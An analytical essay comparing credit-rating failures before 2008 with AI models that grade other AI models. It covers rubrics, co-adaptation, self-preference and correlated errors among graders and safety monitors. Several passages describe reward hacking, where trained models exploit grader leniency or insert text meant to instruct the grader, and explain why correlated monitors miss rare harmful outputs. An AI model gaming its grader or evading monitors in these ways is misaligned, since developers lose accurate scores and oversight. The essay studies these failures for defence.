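# Lessons from credit rating failures for AI systems that grade other AI systems

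## How securities are rated and how AI models grade one another

Credit rating agencies grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave their highest grade to thousands of securities built from American home loans, and many of those securities later failed. The banks that built them knew a good deal about how the agencies decided on grades. AI developers now depend on AI models to score the answers of other AI models, often against written criteria that the graded model's developer also has. Comparing the two bears on how far a grader and the party it grades can come to fit each other, and overlook the same faults, while the grades stay high.

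### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is a letter grade based on an estimate of the chance of default, or of the expected loss, which is that chance multiplied by the share of the money that would be lost in a default. S&P's grades run from AAA through AA and A to BBB, the lowest "investment grade", and then down through the "speculative" or junk grades. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reports that Fitch's ten investment grades spanned yearly default rates of only 0.02 to 0.75 percent, so assigning a bond the right grade requires a very precise estimate.

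John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in manuals that investors bought. Around 1970 the agencies changed to "issuer-pays", the arrangement in which the party seeking a rating chooses the rater and pays the fee. According to Mayer (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs*, the economist Lawrence White suspects that photocopiers led to the change by letting people who had never subscribed get copies of the reports. Under issuer-pays, an agency that graded harshly could lose the customer to a rival.

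By then ratings had legal force. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* traces this to 1936, when a US banking regulator barred banks from buying bonds rated below investment grade. Insurance and pension regulators followed with similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, began using ratings to set how much capital brokers must hold, and it named the agencies whose ratings counted. A bank that held $100 million of mortgage securities needed $1.6 million of capital if they were rated AA or better, and $4 million if they were not. Many funds also followed rules that tied their purchases to ratings. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy, whom *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) cites, says issuers were buying a "regulatory license", without which they could not sell to regulated institutions at all.

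### From home loans to a AAA slice of BBB slices

In an invented example, a bank, called the arranger, pools 1,000 home loans of $100,000 each, $100 million in all. It moves the loans into a separate company, which sells investors claims on the homeowners' payments. The arranger divides these claims into tranches, slices that take losses in a fixed order. If all the claims were equal instead, investors would share every loss equally, and every claim would merit the average grade of the loans. The bottom $5 million takes the first losses, which occur when homeowners stop paying and the sale of their houses doesn't cover what they owe. The next $3 million is graded BBB, and the $15 million above that is graded A and AA. The top $77 million is graded AAA and loses nothing until total losses pass $23 million.

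The upper thresholds in this example are realistic. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, studied securities made from subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). On average, losses of 8 percent of the pool wiped out the BBB slices, and the AAA slices began losing money only when losses reached 23 percent.

Investors were reluctant to buy the BBB slices. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis, quotes a Credit Suisse banker on the solution: "So we created the investor." The new buyer was the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security made by pooling debts, or slices of other securities, and cutting the pool into tranches. Suppose an arranger buys the $3 million BBB slice from each of 20 pools like the one above and combines them into a new $60 million pool. The arranger cuts this pool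 into $15 million of lower slices, which take the first losses, and a $45 million top slice, which an agency rates AAA.

If five of the 20 loan pools lose 8 percent and the others 4 percent, the five dead BBB slices cost the CDO $15 million. Its lower slices are gone and its AAA slice is intact. The outcome is quite different when all 20 pools suffer alike:

| Loss on every loan pool | Each BBB slice | CDO's lower slices ($15m) | CDO's AAA slice ($45m) | AAA slices of the original mortgage securities |
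|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | whole | whole | whole | whole |
| 6.5% | loses half | gone | loses a third | whole |
| 8% | gone | gone | gone | whole |

So the same 8 percent loss leaves one AAA slice untouched and another worthless. Cordell and colleagues note that in early 2007 the consensus forecast for losses on subprime deals was 3 to 5 percent.

Whether the CDO's top slice deserved its rating therefore depended on how likely the pools were to fail together. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two $1 bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. The arranger pools them, and a junior slice takes the first dollar of loss and a senior slice the second. The senior slice fails only if both bonds default, which happens with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the two defaults. That probability is 1 percent with no correlation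 and 2.8 percent with a correlation of 0.2. With perfect correlation it is 10 percent, so the senior slice is no safer than either bond. A second round of pooling relies on the same assumption about correlation. If defaults are independent, the junior slice fails 19 percent of the time. If the arranger then pools it with a junior slice from another pair and cuts the result in two, the new senior slice fails only 3.6 percent of the time (0.19 squared).

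The agencies assumed that correlations between mortgage securities were low. But each security already held loans from many parts of the country, nearly all of them recent. As Cordell and colleagues point out, the securities were much alike, and pooling 20 of them spread the risk only slightly more.

*Economic Considerations in Litigation Against the Credit Rating Agencies* (Zhou and Kumar, 2012) describes how a CDO got its rating. The arranger sent the agency data on the pool of assets. The agency then simulated losses many times, using estimates of how often the assets would default, how much money holders would recover and how strongly defaults would move together. A committee set the final grade and could depart from the model's result. The agency also advised on how large each slice could be at the desired grade. It published its methods, and arrangers could run the rating software themselves.

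Between 2004 and 2006 rising house prices hid the weakness of the loans, and CDO arrangers' demand for BBB slices helped fund more lending. By 2006 Moody's was earning 44 percent of its revenue from securities made by pooling and slicing. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply that year, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, yet almost two-thirds of the CDOs in Cordell and colleagues' count date from 2006 and 2007. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. By mid-2008 the market had in effect shut. Cordell and colleagues put the eventual write-downs at $420 billion, on $641 billion of these CDOs issued since 1999.

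### An AI model as grader

An AI grader is an AI model that scores or ranks the output of another AI model, the graded model. Researchers often call the grader an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) or a "verifier". It is usually a general-purpose model that grades by following a prompt, a text containing instructions, the question, the answer to grade and the required format for the verdict.

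*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for the common formats. In pointwise scoring, the grader receives one answer, writes out its reasoning and then gives a score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and picks the better one. Either prompt can include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the grader's knowledge may be unreliable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that developers mostly use pairwise comparison to collect preferences, while grading and rewards need absolute scores. The better of two answers may still be bad. But absolute scores can shift with the layout of the prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that graders favour score options at particular positions in the list, regardless of the answer.

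A rubric replaces a single impression of quality with a written list of weighted criteria. Because the criteria are explicit, people can read and dispute them, but the graded party can also aim for them. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is a widely used example. Under its grader prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, the grader judges one criterion at a time and gives an explanation and a yes or no. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, though it need not cover every example that follows a "such as". The grader is also given the criterion's point value, as the prompt in *JHealthBench-L* (2026) shows.

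Here is an invented rubric in that style. A user writes that they have taken ibuprofen for a week and their stools have turned black. The graded model tells them to stop the ibuprofen and see a doctor today because their stomach may be bleeding, and it asks whether they take iron tablets. It does not mention aspirin.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get medical care today | +10 | yes | 10 |
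| Explains that black stools can come from stomach bleeding | +6 | yes | 6 |
| Tells the user to stop ibuprofen and to avoid aspirin | +5 | no | 0 |
| Asks about harmless causes, such as iron tablets | +3 | yes | 3 |
| States that black stools are normal with ibuprofen | −8 | no | 0 |

HealthBench's formula, set out in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), adds the points for the criteria met, divides by the sum of the positive points and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The answer scores 19/24, or 0.79. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that also gives credit for each fault avoided, which raises the score to 27/32, or 0.84.

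The score can be wrong because the grader makes a mistake or because the rubric omits something. A lenient grader might accept "stop the ibuprofen" as enough for the third criterion, which would make the score a perfect 1 under either formula. Or the answer might also recommend bismuth subsalicylate to settle the stomach, which is bad advice because the drug is related to aspirin and itself blackens stools. No criterion covers that advice, so even a flawless grader that follows the rubric would leave the score at 0.79.

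AI graders have three main uses, and the effect of a mistake differs for each. The first is measurement. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, uses GPT-5.4-mini to mark answers against a rubric and a reference solution without knowing which system wrote them, and human graders mark a subset as a check. A mistake here misplaces a model in a ranking. The second use is to supply the training reward, the score that training tries to increase, for tasks where no program can check the answer. The same grader then scores the model many thousands of times, so the model can learn to exploit any leniency. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preliminary experiments produced enough adversarial outputs, such as text that tries to give the grader instructions, that rules against them were added to the grader's prompt. The third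 use is checking safety, where the grader reviews what a model wrote or did and flags problems such as help with a weapon or an attempt to deceive. Most of what it reviews will be harmless, so a grader can agree with human reviewers nearly all the time and still miss the rare harmful case.

### Co-adaptation, shared blind spots and self-preference

In co-adaptation, the graded party changes to suit the grader, and the grader's standards or data come to reflect the graded party. Arrangers sized their slices to the agencies' models. The agencies in turn changed their method after subprime loans came to dominate CDOs, giving credit for diversification across dealers, as Cordell and colleagues describe. In AI, *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes methods that draw new criteria from comparisons of the current answers of the model being trained. This is useful because a fixed rubric can miss faults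 that appear only during training, as Mahmoud and colleagues observe. But a rubric that changes with the model may also drift towards rewarding whatever the model already does.

A shared blind spot is an error that the graded model makes and the grader misses for the same reason. Two models that learned from the same outdated drug reference will both accept the same wrong dose, even if they have never interacted. The banks' own losses suggest that banks and rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the top CDO slices, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that they had believed their own models. A bank that had only deceived the rating agency would have had less reason to keep those slices, although the low capital charge on AAA securities was a reason to hold them anyway.

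Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards models with the same developer or base model as the grader. Self-preference, shared blind spots and co-adaptation can each occur without the other two. A grader with self-preference can list every error in its own answer and still add a point for a familiar style. A grader with a shared blind spot can miss an error by a rival company's model because both trained on the same web pages, without favouring any model. Co-adaptation can occur when a model learns that another company's grader rewards long answers and the developers then rewrite the rubric around the long answers they now see, even if nobody overlooks an error.

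### Who plays which part

| Part before 2008 | Measuring models | Training reward | Safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranger: builds the product and wants a high grade | Developer of the graded model | Developer, through a training run that raises the score automatically | Developer of the graded model |
| Rater: issues the grade | AI grader, with the people who wrote its rubric | AI grader that the same developer chose | AI grader run by the developer or by an outside evaluator |
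| Investor: relies on the grade and bears the loss | Customers who choose a model by its score | No clear match: the developer relies on the score, and users bear the later faults | No clear match: users and bystanders bear the loss, and may never see the grade |
| Issuer's fee: makes the rater's income depend on the party it rates | No clear match: an AI grader earns nothing from a kind verdict | No clear match, for the same reason | Partial match: developers pay some of the outside evaluators |

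The closest counterpart to the fee that issuers pay rating agencies is the funding of organisations that assess AI companies. Most of these organisations rely on philanthropy and payments from developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which warns that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may end up rubber-stamping, as happened in finance before 2008. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers also decide which outsiders get access to a model and in what form, and an evaluator can lose that access. An AI grader has no income to protect, so commercial pressure can affect its grades only through the people who pick the model, write its prompt and decide whether to keep a grader that gives low marks.

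## What theory predicts when the graded party knows the criteria

Grades can drift from quality even when the grader is honest and has nothing to gain. Economists described two versions of this problem in the 1970s. Later work quantified how far grades can drift and how much a second grader helps, and examined whether hiding the criteria prevents the drift.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

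In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. That quantity can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. The economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". This is Goodhart's law, and *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still uses the 1975 wording. Many people know a looser version, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

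In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. The popular version leaves out his point that authorities that set a target want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or go easy on a regulated firm that is manipulating the figures. This is the grader's part in co-adaptation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the law's name now covers several distinct ways for a metric to fail.

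The Lucas critique is more specific about the cause. Economists used to compare policies by fitting equations to past data and running them forward under each policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that the equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so changing the policy changes the equations. Economists had written next year's economy as F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the present state, x is policy and other outside influences, θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave, and ε is chance. They held θ fixed while varying x. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule.

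In one of Lucas's examples, producers raise output above its usual level only when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation adds half a percent to output, and that inflation has averaged 2 percent (the figures are invented). In the data, a year of 4 percent inflation then goes with output 1 percent above trend, and a statistician will find a stable trade-off. But if the government holds inflation at 4 percent permanently, producers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. The estimated trade-off gave good forecasts while the old policy lasted, but Lucas concludes that good short-term forecasts are no evidence about what will happen under a different policy.

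Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that an agency's model of mortgage defaults is open to the same objection, because lenders' behaviour changed once they could sell their loans on. The objection also applies to an AI grader. Its developers may find that it agrees closely with human experts, but they usually have to measure this on answers from models that never trained on its scores. Once a model has trained on those scores, it writes a different kind of answer, which the earlier measurement doesn't cover.

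### Why the top-scoring answer is overrated

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of a grader's error that recurs whenever an answer has the same feature, such as extra credit for length or flattery, while noise changes from one run to the next. Bias can distort a ranking when it helps some answers more than others, but not when it adds half a point to every answer.

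Choosing the answer with the highest score inflates scores even when nobody games the grader. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The grader's score is quality plus error. The error includes both bias and noise, follows the same distribution and is independent of quality. A developer draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning score averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of a given score. Only about 1.77 of the 3.55 is therefore quality. The rest is error in the answer's favour, because an answer wins partly by being good and partly by being the kind of answer this grader overrates.

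The developer might then ask a second grader to check the winner. If the two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second grader's score will average 2.66, which is the true 1.77 plus half of the first grader's error.

| Answers drawn | Winning score | True quality of the winner | Second grader's score (error correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.66 |
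| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a modest assumption. If half of the variance in the first grader's error is bias and half is noise, running the same grader a second time gives an error correlation of 0.5. A different model with that correlation is no better a check than a repeat run.

Selection still works in this example. The winner's quality is well above average, and even a perfect grader would have raised it only to 2.51. But the score overstates the gain, and does so more the harder the developer selects. The overstatement is also larger when the candidates are similar in quality. If quality has a variance of 0.25 while the grader's error keeps a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 2.80, of which only 0.56 is quality. This may happen with a model that has already learned most of what a rubric can teach, since its answers no longer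 differ much in the ways the rubric was meant to measure.

Training goes further than selection because it changes which answers the model writes. Picking the best of 100 answers can exploit a bias only as far as one of those answers already does, while a model in training can write more and more of whatever earns the extra credit. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the score's average bias while average true quality stays level or falls. Picking the best of 100 doesn't meet that definition, since quality rises too. A score can therefore be half inflation without any reward hacking by this definition, and a developer who tests only for falling quality would not notice the inflation.

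### When two graders miss the same fault

Many verdicts are a plain yes or no, and there the question is how often a fault gets past everyone. Let each of two graders miss a given fault with probability p. Let M₁ equal 1 if the first grader misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ in the same way for the second. The chance that both miss is the average of M₁ × M₂. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, here p², plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). So:

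chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two graders each miss a fault with probability p = 0.1, both miss it 1 percent of the time when their errors are independent and 3.25 percent of the time when their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.25. The rate more than triples because, when the first grader has missed the fault, the correlation raises the second grader's chance of missing it from 10 percent to 32.5 percent.

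This calculation is the same as the one for the senior slice's risk in Coval and colleagues' two-bond example, with "misses the fault" replacing "defaults". The slice pays if at least one bond pays, just as the fault is found if at least one grader notices it.

Assuming independence produces a larger proportional error when the graders are better. Two graders that each miss only 1 percent of faults would both miss 1 fault in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but about 26 in 10,000 at ρ = 0.25. Failures are similarly rare for AAA securities and for safety checks on AI models, where developers may combine several good monitors to make a rare failure even rarer. In such cases, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the correlation, which is also the hardest number to estimate because joint failures are too rare to count.

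The formula also applies to a graded model and its grader. Suppose that the grader catches a wrong answer only on questions it would have answered correctly itself, and that the graded model gets 20 percent of questions wrong and the grader 10 percent. If their errors are independent, wrong answers that pass make up 2 percent of all answers. If shared blind spots give their errors a correlation of 0.25, that adds 0.25 × √(0.2 × 0.8) × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 3 percentage points. A quarter of the graded model's wrong answers then pass, compared with a tenth if the errors were independent.

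A developer can also average the scores of a whole panel. If each of n graders has an error with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. A panel of m independent graders would have σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective size of the panel:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five graders at ρ = 0.25 are worth 2.5 independent ones. Twenty are worth about 3.5, and adding more never brings the total above 4, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is 2. The same formula applies to pooled debts. If the losses on 20 BBB slices have a correlation of 0.5, a CDO that holds them all spreads its risk about as well as one with 1.9 independent slices.

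The correlation ρ has to be measured, and the Lucas critique applies to that measurement too. Researchers estimate ρ on a set of ordinary answers. If every grader on the panel overrates confident wording, for example, but few of those answers are unusually confident, the estimate will be low. Training against the panel then moves the graded model towards confident answers, where the graders' errors are most correlated.

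### Raters who compete and issuers who shop

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds money to this arithmetic. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default. A rating agency posts its fee, receives a private signal of the investment's quality that is right more often than not, and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors are "trusting" and take ratings at face value. The others understand the agency's incentives but can't see its signal. If an agency calls an investment good against its own signal and the investment then defaults, investors find out and ignore that agency from then on.

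No issuer pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only when it proposes a good one. It inflates ratings whenever the fee is larger than the expected cost of being caught. A larger share of trusting investors raises the fee it can charge for a good rating. In a boom, more investors are trusting and the chance of being caught is lower, so the model predicts that ratings will be least reliable at the peak. Better rating technology has no clear effect on inflation, because it makes a good rating more valuable to trusting investors, which raises the reward for inflating, but also makes a falsely rated investment more likely to be bad and default.

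Bolton and colleagues find that if agencies are truthful, a market with two of them does worse than a market with one, as measured by the total gain to investors, issuers and agencies. The second agency adds a second signal, but the issuer can publish the better rating and withhold the other. Suppose that each agency's signal is right 80 percent of the time. A single truthful agency calls a bad investment good in 20 percent of cases. With two independent agencies, at least one does so in 36 percent of cases, and with five the figure is 67 percent. The result depends on having enough trusting investors, because sophisticated ones treat a missing rating as bad news. One agency is also not always better, since two truthful agencies do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

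When an issuer can choose which rating to show, correlation between the agencies' errors makes it less likely to find a favourable one. At ρ = 0.25, the chance that at least one of the two agencies errs in the issuer's favour falls from 36 to 32 percent, because raters who err together give the issuer less to choose from. Making graders more diverse therefore improves a panel whose verdicts all count, but it helps the graded party if that party can decide which verdict to show.

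Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), whose model Bolton and colleagues discuss, assume that agencies are honest and examine how an asset's complexity affects its ratings. Honest agencies nearly agree on a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by shopping for ratings, but their ratings of a complex asset vary widely, and the highest can be far too high. This reverses the best-of-100 example, since several graders now rate one product. If each rating equals the truth plus an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ, the better of two ratings is on average 0.56σ too high and the best of three 0.85σ too high, so doubling σ doubles the inflation. A developer who tries several AI graders, or several versions of the grading prompt, and reports the highest score would get the same boost, and it should be largest on open-ended tasks, where graders disagree most.

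Bolton and colleagues also let the issuer rebuild a product that has received a bad rating, and this part of their model bears most directly on visible criteria. It makes favorable assumptions about the agency, which has a perfect signal and always tells the truth. All the investors are trusting. The agency gives a good rating to any product whose chance of default is at or below a threshold. The issuer splits a bad investment in two, keeps the junior slice, and strengthens the senior slice only until its chance of default equals the threshold, because it has no reason to go further. Investors pay as though the slice could not default, and they bear the whole loss. A good rating in this model meant no risk until the issuer could restructure, but now some products with that rating are as risky as the threshold allows, even though the agency has neither relaxed its standard nor made a mistake.

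The model's remedies address different parts of the problem. If the issuer pays up front, whatever the rating turns out to be, the agency has no reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still shop for a better one. A rule that forces publication of every rating stops the shopping. But an agency that has already been paid gains nothing by working hard on accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues conclude that someone has to oversee the methods. With AI graders there is no such fee, but shopping and restructuring can happen without one. Shopping requires only that the graded party can choose which grade to show, and restructuring requires only that it knows or can discover the pass mark.

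### Publishing a rule or hiding it

An obvious response is to keep the rule secret. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies whether that works. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses the field's standard model, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. A decision-maker commits to a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Acceptance is worth +1 to a person and rejection −1, so a person will change their features to get in if the effort, measured in the same units, is at most 2. They choose the change that gets them accepted with the least effort, and it doesn't affect their true quality. The decision-maker wants the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded to it.

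Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 based on their account records, and applicants whose honest score is 50 or more will repay. Raising the score costs an applicant 0.2 per point. If the loan is worth 2 to each applicant, they will raise their score by up to 10 points to get it.

| Bar the bank uses | Bar applicants believe in | Honest figures of those accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
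| 50 | 50 | 40 and above | accepts 40 to 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 and above | none |
| 60 | 57 | 60 and above | rejects 50 to 60 |
| 60 | 63 | 53 and above | rejects 50 to 53 |
| 50 | 47 | 50 and above | none |

A bank that expects gaming sets the bar at 60 and announces it. Everyone between 50 and 60 pushes their figure up to 60, so the bank accepts exactly the creditworthy applicants. Those who raised their figure were already creditworthy but have to spend money to qualify.

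If the same bank hides its bar and applicants guess 57, the result is much worse. Those between 57 and 60 think they qualify and do nothing, while those between 50 and 57 move up to 57 and fall short. Because of a three-point error in the guess, the bank turns away every creditworthy applicant between 50 and 60. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they know the rule. They prove that small errors in the estimate can cause large increases in the error rate, and give a condition under which the "price of opacity" is always positive. In their experiments, on synthetic data and on a large set of loan requests, it could be quite large, and secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections to learn from.

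Secrecy can also help the decision-maker, as the last row shows. A bank that made no allowance for gaming and set its bar at 50 does better if applicants underestimate the bar. The theory is therefore an argument against designing a rule to withstand gaming and then hiding it as an extra precaution, not against secrecy in general. Once the rule is hidden, the response it was designed for no longer occurs.

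Secret scoring criteria can also be inferred from the scores. Ghalme and colleagues describe a crowdsourced project in which people donated their data so that others could reconstruct SCHUFA, Germany's secret credit score. A model in training is far better placed to infer the criteria than those volunteers, because it receives a score for every answer it writes. Even if its developer leaves the rubric out of the prompt, the model will still learn much of what the grader rewards.

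Changing a secret rule from time to time may not help either. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that withholding the current rule over repeated rounds can leave the decision-maker worse off when people respond to a weighted average of past rules. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) explores a middle course, where the decision-maker publishes a set of rules it might be using.

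Most rubrics produce a score with many levels, and Hennessy and Goodhart analyse that case. In their model, a statistician fits a scoring rule, with a weight for each feature, to past data that no one had manipulated, and then publishes the rule. People then inflate their features at a known cost. If the cost rises with the square of the change, each person inflates a feature by its weight divided by that feature's cost factor. With weights of 3 and 1 and a cost factor of 1 for both, people add 3 to the first feature and 1 to the second, which raises their scores by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The first feature has three times the weight of the second but adds nine times as much to the score. On a rubric, this would mean checking first for gaming in the criteria that carry the most points.

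The statistician can correct for this by subtracting 10 from everyone's score, which makes the predictions as accurate as before. People keep gaming because anyone who stopped would still lose the 10 points, so the effort is wasted. The correction also requires gaming to be equally hard for everyone, and the statistician must know how hard it is. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ in this respect and the bias can't be removed completely. That seems closer to the position of AI developers, some of whom train directly against a public rubric while others never look at it. Subtracting the average inflation would leave the first group overrated and the second underrated.

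Averaging several rules reduces the waste, especially when the rules differ more. Suppose one rule puts a weight of 4 on the first feature and none on the second, and another does the reverse. Either rule alone inflates scores by 16. Their average puts a weight of 2 on each feature and inflates scores by 8. This is a separate reason to use a varied panel of graders, and it would hold even if the graders' errors were independent.

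### When publishing the criteria helps

In all of these models of scoring rules, people change their features without changing the underlying quality that the features are meant to measure. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2019) variant, which Ghalme and colleagues mention, people can invest effort that changes that quality. Publishing the criteria can then do good, provided that real improvement is the way to meet them that takes the least effort.

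Rubrics for AI models contain criteria of both kinds. In the ibuprofen example, one criterion asked whether the answer tells the user to stop ibuprofen and avoid aspirin. A developer who reads that criterion and trains for it improves the model, at least for users with that problem, because meeting the criterion means giving the right advice. A model can meet a criterion such as "supports its claims with medical sources" without improving if the grader can't look the sources up, because inventing a reference is easier than finding one. The distinction depends on the grader as much as on the wording, since a grader with a search tool would make the second criterion much more like the first. Coverage matters too, because effort that goes into the listed criteria may come at the expense of things the rubric leaves out, such as the bad advice about bismuth subsalicylate.

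Publishing the criteria also makes people's responses easier to predict, even if no one improves. Lucas argued that these responses become predictable only when people understand the rule they are responding to, so policy makers who want to forecast them must tell the public what the rule is. If the bank announces its bar of 60, it can predict what applicants will do without having to guess where they think the bar is.

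The rating agencies do badly on this test. An arranger who had the agency's model could get a higher grade by adding protection beneath the top slice, which would have made that slice safer, or by filling the pool with loans that were riskier than the model's inputs showed. The second method was usually cheaper.

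## What investigators found inside the rating agencies

A bank that wanted a rating for a mortgage security first sent the agency a "tape", a computer file describing every loan in the pool. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, Raiter (2010) described the process at S&P to a US Senate subcommittee. He ran the S&P group that rated home-loan securities from 1995 to 2005. A typical tape held a thousand loans, and some held ten thousand or more, with at least 85 pieces of information about each. S&P's model estimated how likely each loan was to default and combined the results for the pool. It then calculated the "credit enhancement", the size of the cushion against losses that each slice of the security needed beneath it to get a given grade. S&P gave these figures to the bank, which hired S&P if it accepted them.

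So the bank knew the main result before it chose the agency. A committee checked that the analysts had run the pool correctly, but it didn't vote on the model's figures. S&P also didn't check whether the loan data on the tape were accurate. According to Raiter, the firm discouraged analysts from even using the term "due diligence", for fear of legal liability. Instead, the sellers promised that the data were accurate and that they would buy back any loan with false data. Because the firms making these promises included Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, Raiter's group asked S&P's corporate analysts to help score how much the promises were worth, but the corporate analysts had no staff to spare.

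### How arrangers used the agency's model

For some CDOs, Moody's required the rated party to run Moody's own software. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describe how Moody's rated a CDO before its manager had bought all the assets. Because the pool was incomplete, Moody's modelled the limits the manager had agreed to, such as those on the pool's average rating and average life. Once the manager had bought the assets, it had to enter them into Moody's model and check that their correlation fitted the assumption behind the rating.

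An arranger with the model could work backwards from the grade it wanted. In an example with invented figures, an arranger plans a $1 billion CDO of BBB mortgage slices and wants 76 percent of it to be AAA. It enters a trial pool, and the model supports only 73 percent. The arranger swaps some of the mortgage slices for securities backed by car loans, which the model treats as nearly independent of mortgages, and the figure rises to 75. It then replaces several of the remaining slices with others that have the same rating but pay more interest, and counts the extra income as a further cushion. The model now supports 76 percent, and the arranger submits the deal knowing roughly what the result will be. If AAA investors accept 1.5 percentage points less interest than the buyers of lower slices, every extra point of AAA saves $150,000 a year.

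The last swap is the dangerous one because the model uses securities' ratings but not their yields. When two securities have the same rating, investors usually consider the one with the higher yield riskier. An arranger who looks for the most interest at a given rating will therefore tend to fill the pool with assets whose risk the model understates. This can happen without anyone knowing where the model is wrong, just as it can when someone chooses the highest-scoring of 100 answers.

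Arrangers were open about designing deals to get high ratings. For *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) drew on 87 interviews with people in these markets, 29 of them from before the crisis. One interviewee explained in June 2006 that the business was to create highly rated slices that paid more than other securities with the same rating, because rules obliged many investors to buy by rating. When SEC staff examined the agencies, they also pointed to arrangers' flexibility in adjusting a deal's structure, according to SEC Actions in *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*. An arranger who wants a better rating only has to change the pool of assets, whereas an ordinary company has to change its business. Neither MacKenzie nor the SEC staff counted how many versions of a deal arrangers typically tried.

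The traditional buyers of BBB slices had once provided a check on arrangers that did not depend on ratings. They often asked for the loan tapes and took up to a week to study them, and some had their own default models. If they found a pocket of very risky loans, they could refuse to buy until the arranger changed the pool. But MacKenzie reports that by late 2006 CDOs were buying about 90 percent of newly issued BBB subprime slices. CDO managers needed assets to complete their deals and earn their fees, so they bought slices even from lenders they distrusted.

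### Average credit scores and loan-by-loan scoring

According to a popular account of the crisis, the agencies looked only at a pool's average credit score, and banks exploited this by mixing very weak borrowers with strong ones. This would fool a rater that used only averages. Suppose 25 percent of borrowers with a score of 560 default, compared with 10 percent at 630 and 3 percent at 700. A pool split evenly between 560s and 700s has the same average score as a pool of 630s, but 14 percent of its loans default instead of 10 percent.

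Raiter's testimony contradicts this account for S&P. From 1996, its model calculated a default probability for every loan from the borrower's credit score and the other data on the tape. Before that, S&P had scored loans by fixed rules and relied on the quality grade the bank had given each loan.

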